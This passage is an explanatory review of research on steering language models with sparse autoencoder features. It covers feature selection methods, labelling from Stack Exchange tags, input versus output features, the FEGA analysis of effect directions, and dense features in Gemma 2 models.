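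Despite the name, a lower C means the model is more confident. The general form averages over the k most likely tokens, but k = 1 gave the best results. The researchers give the model the neutral phrase "From my experience," and record how much C changes when they amplify a feature tenfold. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 before the edit, raising the top probability to 0.9 changes C by −0.59, and lowering it to 0.2 changes C by +0.92. Features with large changes in either direction become candidates for steering.

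This measures only the strength of an effect, so an edit that replaced one confident prediction with a different, equally confident one would leave C unchanged. A feature that produces a large change might also do something unrelated to its label. The measurement also uses a single phrase, and a feature could behave differently after other text.

Even so, the selected features steered much better. Averaged over the three models, the steering score was 0.15 without selection and 0.34 with selection by token confidence. Selection by the output score, an earlier measure of whether a feature promotes the tokens associated with it, gave 0.26. The paper reports a 52.5% improvement over the output score, but this figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. Calculated directly from the scores, the average improvement is about 30%. For Gated SAEs on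 Gemma-2-9B, however, token confidence did worse than the output score, at 0.143 compared with 0.389.

The gain over unselected features is probably somewhat inflated by luck, because the researchers tried several selections for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. The selections ranged from a handful of features with the largest changes to the most extreme 20% in each direction.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell from 0.298 to 0.08, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.22. At an L0 of 50, it fell from 0.54 to 0.25, and its interval now included zero. The researchers conclude that interpretability scores are a poor guide for choosing an SAE to steer with. This is well-supported practical advice, at least for dictionaries of this one width.

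A feature's meaning may still matter to its effect. The interpretability score is still based on 100 random features, while the new steering score is based on a small selected group that may be more or less interpretable than average. A score from a few features is also noisier than one from 100, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. A better test would compare each feature's interpretability with its own steering score.

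### Features labelled from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had underrated SAEs because the automated labels were poor. They replaced these labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb", for example. They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and matched features to tags as follows:

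1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active.
2. Predict that the post has a given tag if this share is above a threshold, and try thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Compare the predictions with the real tags, and keep the threshold that gives the best match.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, then keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

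The match score is a modified version of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts the feature correctly identifies, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. Ordinary F1 scores for rare and common tags aren't comparable, so the weight w makes the score behave as if every tag were on 0.1% of posts. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. The method therefore favors features with high precision, even if their recall is low.

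It also selects for features that stay active through much of a text, since even the lowest threshold requires a feature to fire on more than 5% of a post's tokens. In the dictionaries that Jørgensen and Hansen used, the average feature fires on fewer than 0.01% of tokens. Features that pass are likely to represent the topic of a text, such as dinosaurs or Formula 1, which is much easier to work into an answer than a particular token or a type of notation.

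The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features and L0s of 11 and 10, respectively. The scores were generally well above those in AxBench, and with the tags from several forums they were about as high as the LoRA baseline. The improvement also appeared at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. The claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds for the difference in means but not for prompting, which still scored higher.

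The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench and its automated labels. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with those labels, probably because tags are simpler concepts. LoRA was not rerun with the tags, and it might well have improved too. But simpler concepts can't explain all of the SAEs' gain, because the tags also closed most of the large gap between SAE features and prompting on the concept rating alone.

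Jørgensen and Hansen also repeated the test without the output score, choosing features only by how well their activations matched the tags. Performance fell only modestly, which surprised them. This is stronger evidence for interpretability than anything in the 90-SAE study, but it may not hold for other models. They did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

### Labels, directions or the choice of features?

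When an edit scores zero for its concept, the label may be wrong, the direction may have too little effect, or the language model judging the text may have made a mistake. The judge made such a mistake when Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "Spain" feature and asked for a block of code. The model wrote its code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave some of the steered texts higher ratings than the judge did.

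Jørgensen and Hansen separated the effect of feature choice from the effect of labeling by restoring the old automated labels to the features their method had selected, then comparing them with random features that also had automated labels. The selected features still steered better, so some of the improvement came from choosing better features rather than describing them better.

Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose features and got no improvement in steering, but they needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, even if the dictionary contained nothing suitable. Jørgensen and Hansen could take the best matches among all features and all tags, and ignore any tag without a good match. They showed that an SAE contains some features that do what their labels suggest and that labelled data can find them, but not that it has such a feature for every concept a user might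 want.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that their scores may also be better because they tuned the steering strength for each feature, while AxBench, by their description, used one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues report that AxBench also chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per feature, which may have helped a little.

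The 90-SAE study is closer to AxBench in this respect, since its main result is an average over random features. Its unselected scores, between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three models, are also close to AxBench's 0.165. An average like this mostly depends on how many features in a dictionary have any useful effect. A researcher who needs only one good feature and can test candidates may do much better than the average.

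None of these scores measures stability directly. A feature that works perfectly on one instruction in ten and fails on the rest averages 0.2, the same as a feature that works passably on two in ten and fails on the rest. The average also doesn't show whether an edit fails because it adds too little of the concept or because it damages the rest of the answer.

### Is an L0 near 200 better for steering?

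Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probing tests favoured an L0 near 200, and they suspected that lower values harm steering by mixing several concepts into one feature. The 90-SAE study includes dictionaries with L0 values of 160 and 320, and the correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.18 at each. These correlations can't show which L0 steers best, because each one only compares dictionaries with the same L0.

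The correlations by architecture are a slightly better hint because each covers all six L0 levels. Interpretability was generally highest at a low L0, and in four of the five architectures the more interpretable SAEs tended to steer better. This suggests that dictionaries with an L0 well below 200 steered no worse than denser ones, and perhaps a little better. But each group again combines three models, so differences between models could explain the pattern. After selection by token confidence, only TopK SAEs still showed a clear positive correlation.

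Jørgensen and Hansen's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a low L0 harms steering. Their dictionaries have an L0 of 10 or 11, about a twentieth of 200, and are four times as wide as those in the probing tests. The greater width should, if anything, require a higher L0. Yet steering hardly changed when they switched to higher-L0 SAEs for the same layers.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They used 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0 at the same layer to make models refuse harmful requests. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently tracked the trade-off between safety and general performance, although these edits often changed many features at once.

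These results count against the claim that a very low L0 makes good steering impossible. They don't show that each feature represents a single concept, because AxBench's ratings would rarely reveal mixing. If a "baseball" direction also contained some "stadium" and some "American football", an answer about all three could still get the top rating for baseball. The instruction and fluency ratings would fall only if the extra topics displaced the answer or made it read badly. Selection may also have filtered out mixed features, since a feature that fires on several unrelated subjects would cause many false positives and probably not match any tag well. An experiment on whether L0 affects mixing in real edits would have to measure the unwanted concepts as well as the intended one.

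### Sparsity and unintended drift

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, did measure unwanted changes, though for a different kind of edit. They compared autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty to otherwise identical ones trained with an L2 penalty, which sums the squared activations. Only the L1 penalty produces a sparse code, because it pulls every active feature towards zero with the same force, λ, however small its activation. The L2 penalty pulls an activation f with force 2λf, which weakens as f shrinks, so most features end up small but not zero.

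The task was to find a short, safe or long path through a grid. The researchers made a prototype for each kind of path by averaging the codes of many examples. They then steered by changing the whole code in small steps towards the target prototype, and recorded how far the code moved relative to the other two. They call this unintended movement drift. Both types of autoencoder got about equally close to the target, but the L2 version had more drift in all three models tested, up to 4.9 times as much at the larger of two penalty strengths.

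The result fits the idea that sparse codes keep concepts separate, but the experiment differs from editing a single SAE feature. The autoencoders were small, with 256 or 512 features, and worked on attention queries, the vectors a model uses to select which earlier tokens to draw on. Each step could change many features at once. Drift was also measured as a distance within the autoencoder's code, so it may not correspond to a change in what the model writes.

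The closest evidence on the model's behaviour compares steering the sparse code with applying the same method directly to the query vectors. Steering the sparse code produced correct paths slightly more often, by at most 1.5 percentage points. It also produced fewer invalid paths, such as ones that ran into a wall, than direct steering did. The difference was 0.5 to 6.6 points and held for every model and every kind of path. In this task, the sparse code did more to prevent damage than to strengthen the intended effect.

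## Why can a feature with a clear meaning have unpredictable effects?

A feature's label usually describes what activates it, but its effect on the output depends partly on the model's later layers. A feature can therefore respond to a single concept and still push the output towards something else, or push it differently in different contexts.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly make certain tokens more likely. They tell the two apart with the logit lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary by applying the model's output matrix to a feature's decoder direction, much as Minegishi and colleagues did. Let ℓ be the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

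The input score compares ℓ with the tokens that activate the feature. The researchers take up to 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and collect the most active token from each in a set T:

S_in = share of the tokens in T that are also in ℓ

The output score requires an edit. The researchers give the model the neutral phrase "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then find the token in ℓ that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, the score is

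P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

S_out = P with the edit − P without it

Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and any token with a sizeable probability ranks near the top, so the bracketed term is almost exactly 1. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the best token in ℓ. A feature that made all 20 tokens equally likely, at 5% each, would score only about 0.05.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Weak and moderate steering did not bring up the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 has "hair" at the top of ℓ, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the best strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

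Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Those that did often promoted words that go with the detected word instead of the word itself, so amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

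### How much does the output score help?

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in short steered continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. About a third to a half of this gain came from the choice of layer, since features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 without filtering by output score. The test is also partly circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

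AxBench is a better test because its judge looks for the labelled concept. The table shows steering scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
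| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The researchers report that their filtered features scored two to three times as high as the published AxBench results. But compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from the published ones because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

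Their way of averaging may also have contributed, because they average each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer scores 0 on its own, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. The comparison with ReFT-r1 is also uneven, because the filtered score leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, while ReFT-r1 was scored on every concept.

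Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, got a less favourable result for layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They plotted the steering score against the share of 500 AxBench concepts that a filter keeps, and measured the area under the curve. Their own filter, which uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and what it promotes, beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, which implies that the output-score filter was about 6% worse than no filter. This measure averages over all cut-offs, so a strict cut-off could still have helped, but the benefit in the 9B model evidently doesn't carry over automatically.

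### How often do the two ends differ?

Liu and colleagues also measured how often a feature's effect on the output matches what activates it. They built a language-model agent that describes what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and tests each description separately. For the input, the agent writes texts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't. For the output, it amplifies the feature and checks which tokens become more or less likely.

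Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 received reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what output they promote. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of these 215 features. For 63.7% the concepts were different but related, and for the remaining 7% the researchers found no connection. For example, one feature responds to "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

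Many of the related pairs would cause no trouble in practice. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, which is probably what a user steering towards tourism wants. But another responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which few people would guess from a label about isolation. The share of features with surprising effects is therefore probably well below 70.7%, although it depends on what counts as surprising. A language model helped sort the pairs, and the researchers reviewed its decisions.

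### Why activations don't settle the matter

Better labels would not make a feature's effects predictable if they were based only on ordinary text. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there.

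Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an edit moves activations in a direction in which they don't vary in the data, statistics computed from activations and outputs can't determine the size of the effect or even its sign. The theorem allows for a wide class of response functions, but for a particular model whose weights are available, the gradient supplies the missing information, as in the first-order estimate.

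On four model-SAE pairs, the researchers compared gradients with linear probes, which estimate an effect from how activations and outputs vary together. When ablating a feature changed the output, the gradient had predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted zero for any feature that was inactive there.

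In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit was a quarter as large. The 23rd-ranked feature was associated with the right answer but made it less likely. The researchers chose the example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

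*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The researchers selected 300 features partly because their activations correlated with whether the model's answers were correct. Ablating a single feature changed the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, by only about 0.01 percentage points on average.

Guo and colleagues found that gradients still predicted the sign of nearly all steering effects when the dose equalled a feature's maximum activation. But at five times the maximum, most estimates had errors of more than half their own size.

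### Unexpected effects on social bias

Features can also affect topics that never activate them. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. They chose the features by the contexts that activate them and tested each one on every evaluation. The model's general knowledge fell only slightly at steering factors between −5 and 5, but it fell quickly with stronger steering.

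Increasing the factor for the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the label doesn't mention age. The label only describes the text on which the feature fires, discussions of gender bias, so readers can't tell from it whether amplifying the feature will make answers more or less biased. When the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse, it added a comment about women in nursing at a factor of 5, but wrote about women in elementary teaching instead at a factor of 12.

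The political features were more effective at changing their target answers. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased that share by 3.9 points.

Some of this spillover probably comes from associations in the model itself, because prompts had similar effects. Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, told the model to take various positions on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights, and 51% when told to be generally against abortion. A feature that represented only opposition to abortion might therefore still affect answers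 on immigration. The prompts didn't have a consistent effect either, since telling the model to strongly support abortion rights produced 41% anti-immigration answers.

Some of the broad effects were beneficial. Amplifying a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower all nine kinds of bias in the test without reducing accuracy. But the researchers studied only 29 of millions of features, sampled only ten answers to each multiple-choice question, and applied steering to the question as well as the answer. The study shows that a feature can have large side effects that its label doesn't indicate, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

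### When editing features changes nothing

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits could correct a model's mistakes. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was given 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action. It missed 79 of these hazards. Yet a linear probe on its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time, so the activations contained information that the answers didn't reflect.

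The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer and found 3,695 features whose activations were associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to their average activation in correctly flagged cases, then to twice that value. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 misses or changed any of the 65 correct answers. Clamping random features also had no effect.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits, but the edits may instead have been too weak. The clamp values were averages over whole cases, so they may have been far below the levels the features reached on individual tokens, and could even have lowered some activations. The SAE was also unusual because the researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens and its L0 was 1,455, about 9% of the dictionary.

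The scoring may also have hidden some changes, because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed similar advice in other words. A refined search showed that the unedited model had flagged about 105 hazards, so roughly half of the 79 recorded misses were probably scoring errors.

The model's answers could be steered in another way. In the same study, pushing activations at a later layer strongly along the average difference between flagged and missed cases corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disturbed 4 of the 65 correct answers. Random SAE edits also had no effect, so we can't tell whether the features were poorly chosen or the edits were too weak. The experiment is good evidence that thousands of statistically significant features don't guarantee a useful edit, though it tells us little about better-trained SAEs.

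### Value-like and pointer-like features

Even if a feature clearly affects the output, its effect may depend on the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from programming to explain why. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. A feature for Paris, for example, might have much the same effect whether the text is about France's capital or tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies.

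In one task, the prompt contains a random sequence of words such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged". The sequence appears again later in the prompt, up to "berry", and the model has to continue with "enlarged". Other prompts use different words and so have different answers. A feature that helps with copying would have to promote "enlarged" in the first prompt and some other word in the next, so its effect on the output changes even though its role stays the same.

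To find pointer-like features, the researchers used this task and three others in which the prompt sets the rules: matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating words. They built 50,000 examples of each task from 1,000 families of prompts. They kept features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of all examples and, within at least 90% of the families, in at least 90% of the queries. This left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. They took value-like features from the RAVEL benchmark, where a search had selected features for changing which country the model says a city is in.

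The researchers then ablated each pointer-like set as a group. In the word-matching task, a prompt might establish that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", and the model has to answer "find" when both words appear among distractors. On examples the model had answered correctly, ablating nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 trials.

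The selected features did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points, for a ReLU SAE on the copying task, and the largest was 82.1 points, for a Matryoshka SAE on the task with made-up rules. This is strong evidence that the sets matter for the model's performance, but not that each feature in them does.

### Measuring the shape of a feature's effects

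Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to find out whether a single feature affects the output in the same way each time. It works as follows:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
2. In each context, replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and record the logits.
3. Do the same with the feature removed from the reconstruction.
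4. Subtract the first set of logits from the second to get the change, Δ.
5. Compare the directions of these changes across contexts, ignoring their sizes.

Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so they differ only in the feature. Features with fewer than eight usable contexts are left out. The main measure is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different contexts:

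C = average over all pairs i ≠ k of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ)

C is 1 when every change points the same way and 0 when the changes are all at right angles to each other. When the changes are equal in size and there are many contexts, C is roughly the square of Duan's stability score, which compares each change with the average change.

A low C can arise in several ways. If a feature pushes the logits one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in two others, C is −1/3, although all four changes lie on one line. FEGA therefore checks for the following patterns in order and assigns the first that fits:

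- One direction: C is at least 0.8.
- An axis: the changes lie mostly along one line, with at least 15% on each side.
- Several clusters: the changes form two to four groups, each with an internal agreement of at least 0.7.
- A low-dimensional span: up to eight dimensions account for at least 90% of the variation in direction.
- Low-dimensional variation around an average: the changes share an average direction, and two to four dimensions account for at least 80% of the differences from it.

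Most of these patterns have to pass further checks. For example, the clusters must remain when the analysis leaves out some contexts. A feature that fits none of the patterns counts as diffuse if it meets the criteria for having effects spread over many dimensions, and as "undefined" if it doesn't.

### Few features have one fixed effect

The researchers applied FEGA to three SAEs for the layer-12 residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. The table gives the share of analysed features in each class. The pointer-like columns combine the four tasks, so they count a feature more than once if it was selected in several tasks.

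| Pattern | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, ReLU | Pointer-like, TopK | Pointer-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features analysed | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 135 | 50 | 54 |
| One direction | 0.06% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Axis | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several clusters | 0% | 0.9% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-dimensional span | 10.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
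| Variation around an average | 3.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close to one line, but unclear | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 21.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 46.3% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features had effects in one direction. The undefined features didn't have effects in one direction either, so they don't weaken the finding that fixed directions are rare under this definition. But they make up over half of all the analysed features and show no clear pattern, which limits what can be concluded about the alternatives. The percentages for pointer-like features with effects in one direction are based on only three cases.

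Value-like features had low-dimensional effects much more often than pointer-like features, whose effects usually spanned several dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating a feature for France might make the model more likely to predict another country in one prompt and another language in the next. Steering along a single direction might then change related predictions too. Features in the "variation around an average" class may still work fairly well for steering, because their effects share a component.

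### Do these results apply to steering?

The 0.8 threshold is strict. It corresponds to a stability of about 0.89 on Duan's scale, and a feature that falls just short of it could still be quite dependable. Cosine similarity over the whole vocabulary can also be low when the intended effect is perfectly stable. Suppose an edit raises the logit of "France" by 3 in every context and moves the logit of each of the other roughly 256,000 tokens up or down by 0.02, in a pattern that is unrelated from one context to the next. Together, the small shifts have a length of about 10, so the cosine similarity between two contexts is only about 0.08. Someone who only wants the model to mention France would still consider this edit reliable.

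The selection criteria also affect the comparison. Pointer-like features had to fire in nearly every example, whatever the answer, which excludes any feature tied to one answer. This makes it less surprising that their effects have no fixed direction. The value-like set is broad, with 12,900 features for the ReLU SAE, almost a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them may have little to do with countries.

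All the measurements come from a single layer about halfway through one model. Arad and colleagues found low output scores in the middle layers of the same model and much higher ones near the end, so fixed output directions may be more common in later layers.

FEGA also measures ablation at a single position, where a feature's contribution may be tiny. It doesn't account for the size of the effects, so rounding errors could make a weak but consistent effect look scattered. Steering usually adds much more of the feature's direction, and at many positions. If enough is added, that direction outweighs the rest of the activation, so the effects may become more similar across contexts.

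Pointer-like features may have predictable effects even if those effects don't share a fixed direction. If ablating a copying feature always lowers the logit of whichever word comes next in the sequence, the effect can be predicted from the prompt, even though the changes in "enlarged" and "car" have no direction in common. The group ablations are consistent with this, since they reliably made the model fail at the task. A direct test would ablate one feature at a time and measure the change in the correct answer's logit in each prompt.

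## What do features that fire on many tokens do when edited?

A feature that fires on 40% of tokens is hard to label, because those tokens may have little in common. Ablating it also alters the model's activations on 80 times as many tokens as ablating a feature that fires on 0.5% of them. Researchers often dismissed such dense features as noise from training. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest that some of them do affect the output, but a label based on the texts that activate them would rarely predict how.

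### The spread of firing frequencies

Firing frequencies span several powers of ten, so researchers usually plot them on a log scale. Most features form a broad hump in the middle. Rare features, which may fire once in 100,000 or a million tokens, are to the left, and a thin tail of dense features is to the right. Dead features have a frequency of zero, which a log scale can't show, so plots leave them out or give them a separate bar.

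Zhengfu He and colleagues checked the training of Llama Scope by measuring how many features fired very rarely or very often. They were satisfied if about 10% of features stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens, and accepted more in wider dictionaries. They also aimed for fewer than 2% of features to fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

Not all of the inactive features are dead. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never firing, and one that fires on one token in a million has a 90% chance.

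A finished dictionary with the intended L0 always meets the 2% limit. Its features' firing frequencies add up to L0, which is 50 in these dictionaries, so fewer than 500 features can fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Five hundred features would be 1.5% of the narrower dictionary and 0.4% of the wider one.

The whole distribution lay further to the left in the wider dictionaries. They have four times as many features at the same L0, so their mean frequency is a quarter as high, a shift of 0.6 on the log10 scale.

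### By-products of training or real signals?

One reason to distrust dense features is that the usual sparsity penalties do little to prevent them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an L0 penalty depends only on how often features fire on average. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. Training will therefore keep a dense feature if it reduces the reconstruction error enough, whether or not it means anything.

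Gao and colleagues found another reason in their GPT-2 small SAEs. The ten densest features often included two with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense of the two never seemed interpretable. The researchers suspected an optimisation failure, where one feature mainly cancels activations that the other should not have had. But the two densest features overall were always interpretable. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more towards the end of the context, and the other fired on about 35%, more towards the beginning.

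Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense features regardless of the data. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features (all weighted sums of their directions) from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features.

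The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense features than the original, while removing the other features had no such effect. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't remove the dense features, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each one matches a concept. The dense subspace probably accounts for much more of the variance than the comparison subspace, and an SAE might use dense features to reconstruct any part of the activations that is large on most tokens. A comparison that removed equal amounts of variance would help distinguish these explanations.

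The individual features also seem less reliable than the subspace. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same question, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different features. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense features are active together so often that training for sparsity does little to favor one set of directions over another. A single dense feature may therefore mix two signals, such as the distance from the start of a sentence and the distance from the start of a paragraph.

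### Opposite pairs and how to edit them

Sun and colleagues also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They measured this with a score for each feature i:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

A feature's score is close to 1 if another feature has an opposite encoder vector and decoder direction. Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but the researchers found none. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

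Opposite pairs aren't necessarily a fault. Feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs one feature for a quantity's positive values and another for its negative values. The workshop paper reports that the two features in a pair never fire on the same token, which fits this explanation better than the idea that one feature cancels the other.

If features A and B have exactly opposite directions, adding A's direction is the same as subtracting B's, so steering with A also suppresses whatever B represents. Clamping A can fail when B is active. For example, if B has an activation of 30 on some token and a researcher clamps A to 20, the clamp adds 20 units along A's direction, but the net result is still 10 units in B's direction. To reliably get a net value on A's side, the researcher has to remove B's contribution first.

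### What dense features respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six types, using a separate test for each.

| Type | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, ignoring sign |
| Context-binding | A concept that is current in the text, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way |
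| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the scores of the next tokens | More than 20% of the encoder vector lies in the ten weakest directions of the output matrix |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Word class predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 |
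| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Some of these signals are useful on almost every token. For example, a model needs information about its position in a sentence to predict a full stop. Features that track sentences and paragraphs were prominent in the first ten layers. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks.

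Alphabet features were dense only at the last layer, where 21 of them accounted for about a fifth of all dense features. One fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after this layer, so adding an alphabet feature's direction should change the scores of the tokens it affects fairly directly. A label based on the tokens a feature promotes would probably predict the effect of this edit well, although Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

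The six types cover less than half of the dense features. The researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Dense features also occur in other kinds of dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a related network that predicts the outputs of a model's layers from their inputs. Six had plausible interpretations, including commas, line breaks and words that carry content. The researchers had expected such general features to split into narrower ones, because the transcoder had 30 million features. They found no pairs of opposite features, possibly because a transcoder represents changes to the activations, and a change and its reverse need not be equally common.

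### Steering towards whatever the text is about

Context-binding features come closest to a direct test of what features that fire on many tokens do when edited. They occur mainly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text. In one document, a layer 12 feature fired on facts about casinos, while its opposite fired on passages about the search for a buyer. In another document, one of these two features fired on text about healthcare and the other on text about a press conference.

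Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs as follows:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases in it on which each feature fired for at least five tokens in a row.
2. Let the model continue the text without steering.
3. Remove the component of the activation that lies along the pair's directions, then add one feature's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text. Do this at the last token throughout generation.
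4. Repeat the previous step with the opposite feature.
5. Ask another language model whether each continuation is closer to the phrases of the first feature, closer to those of the second, or unclear.

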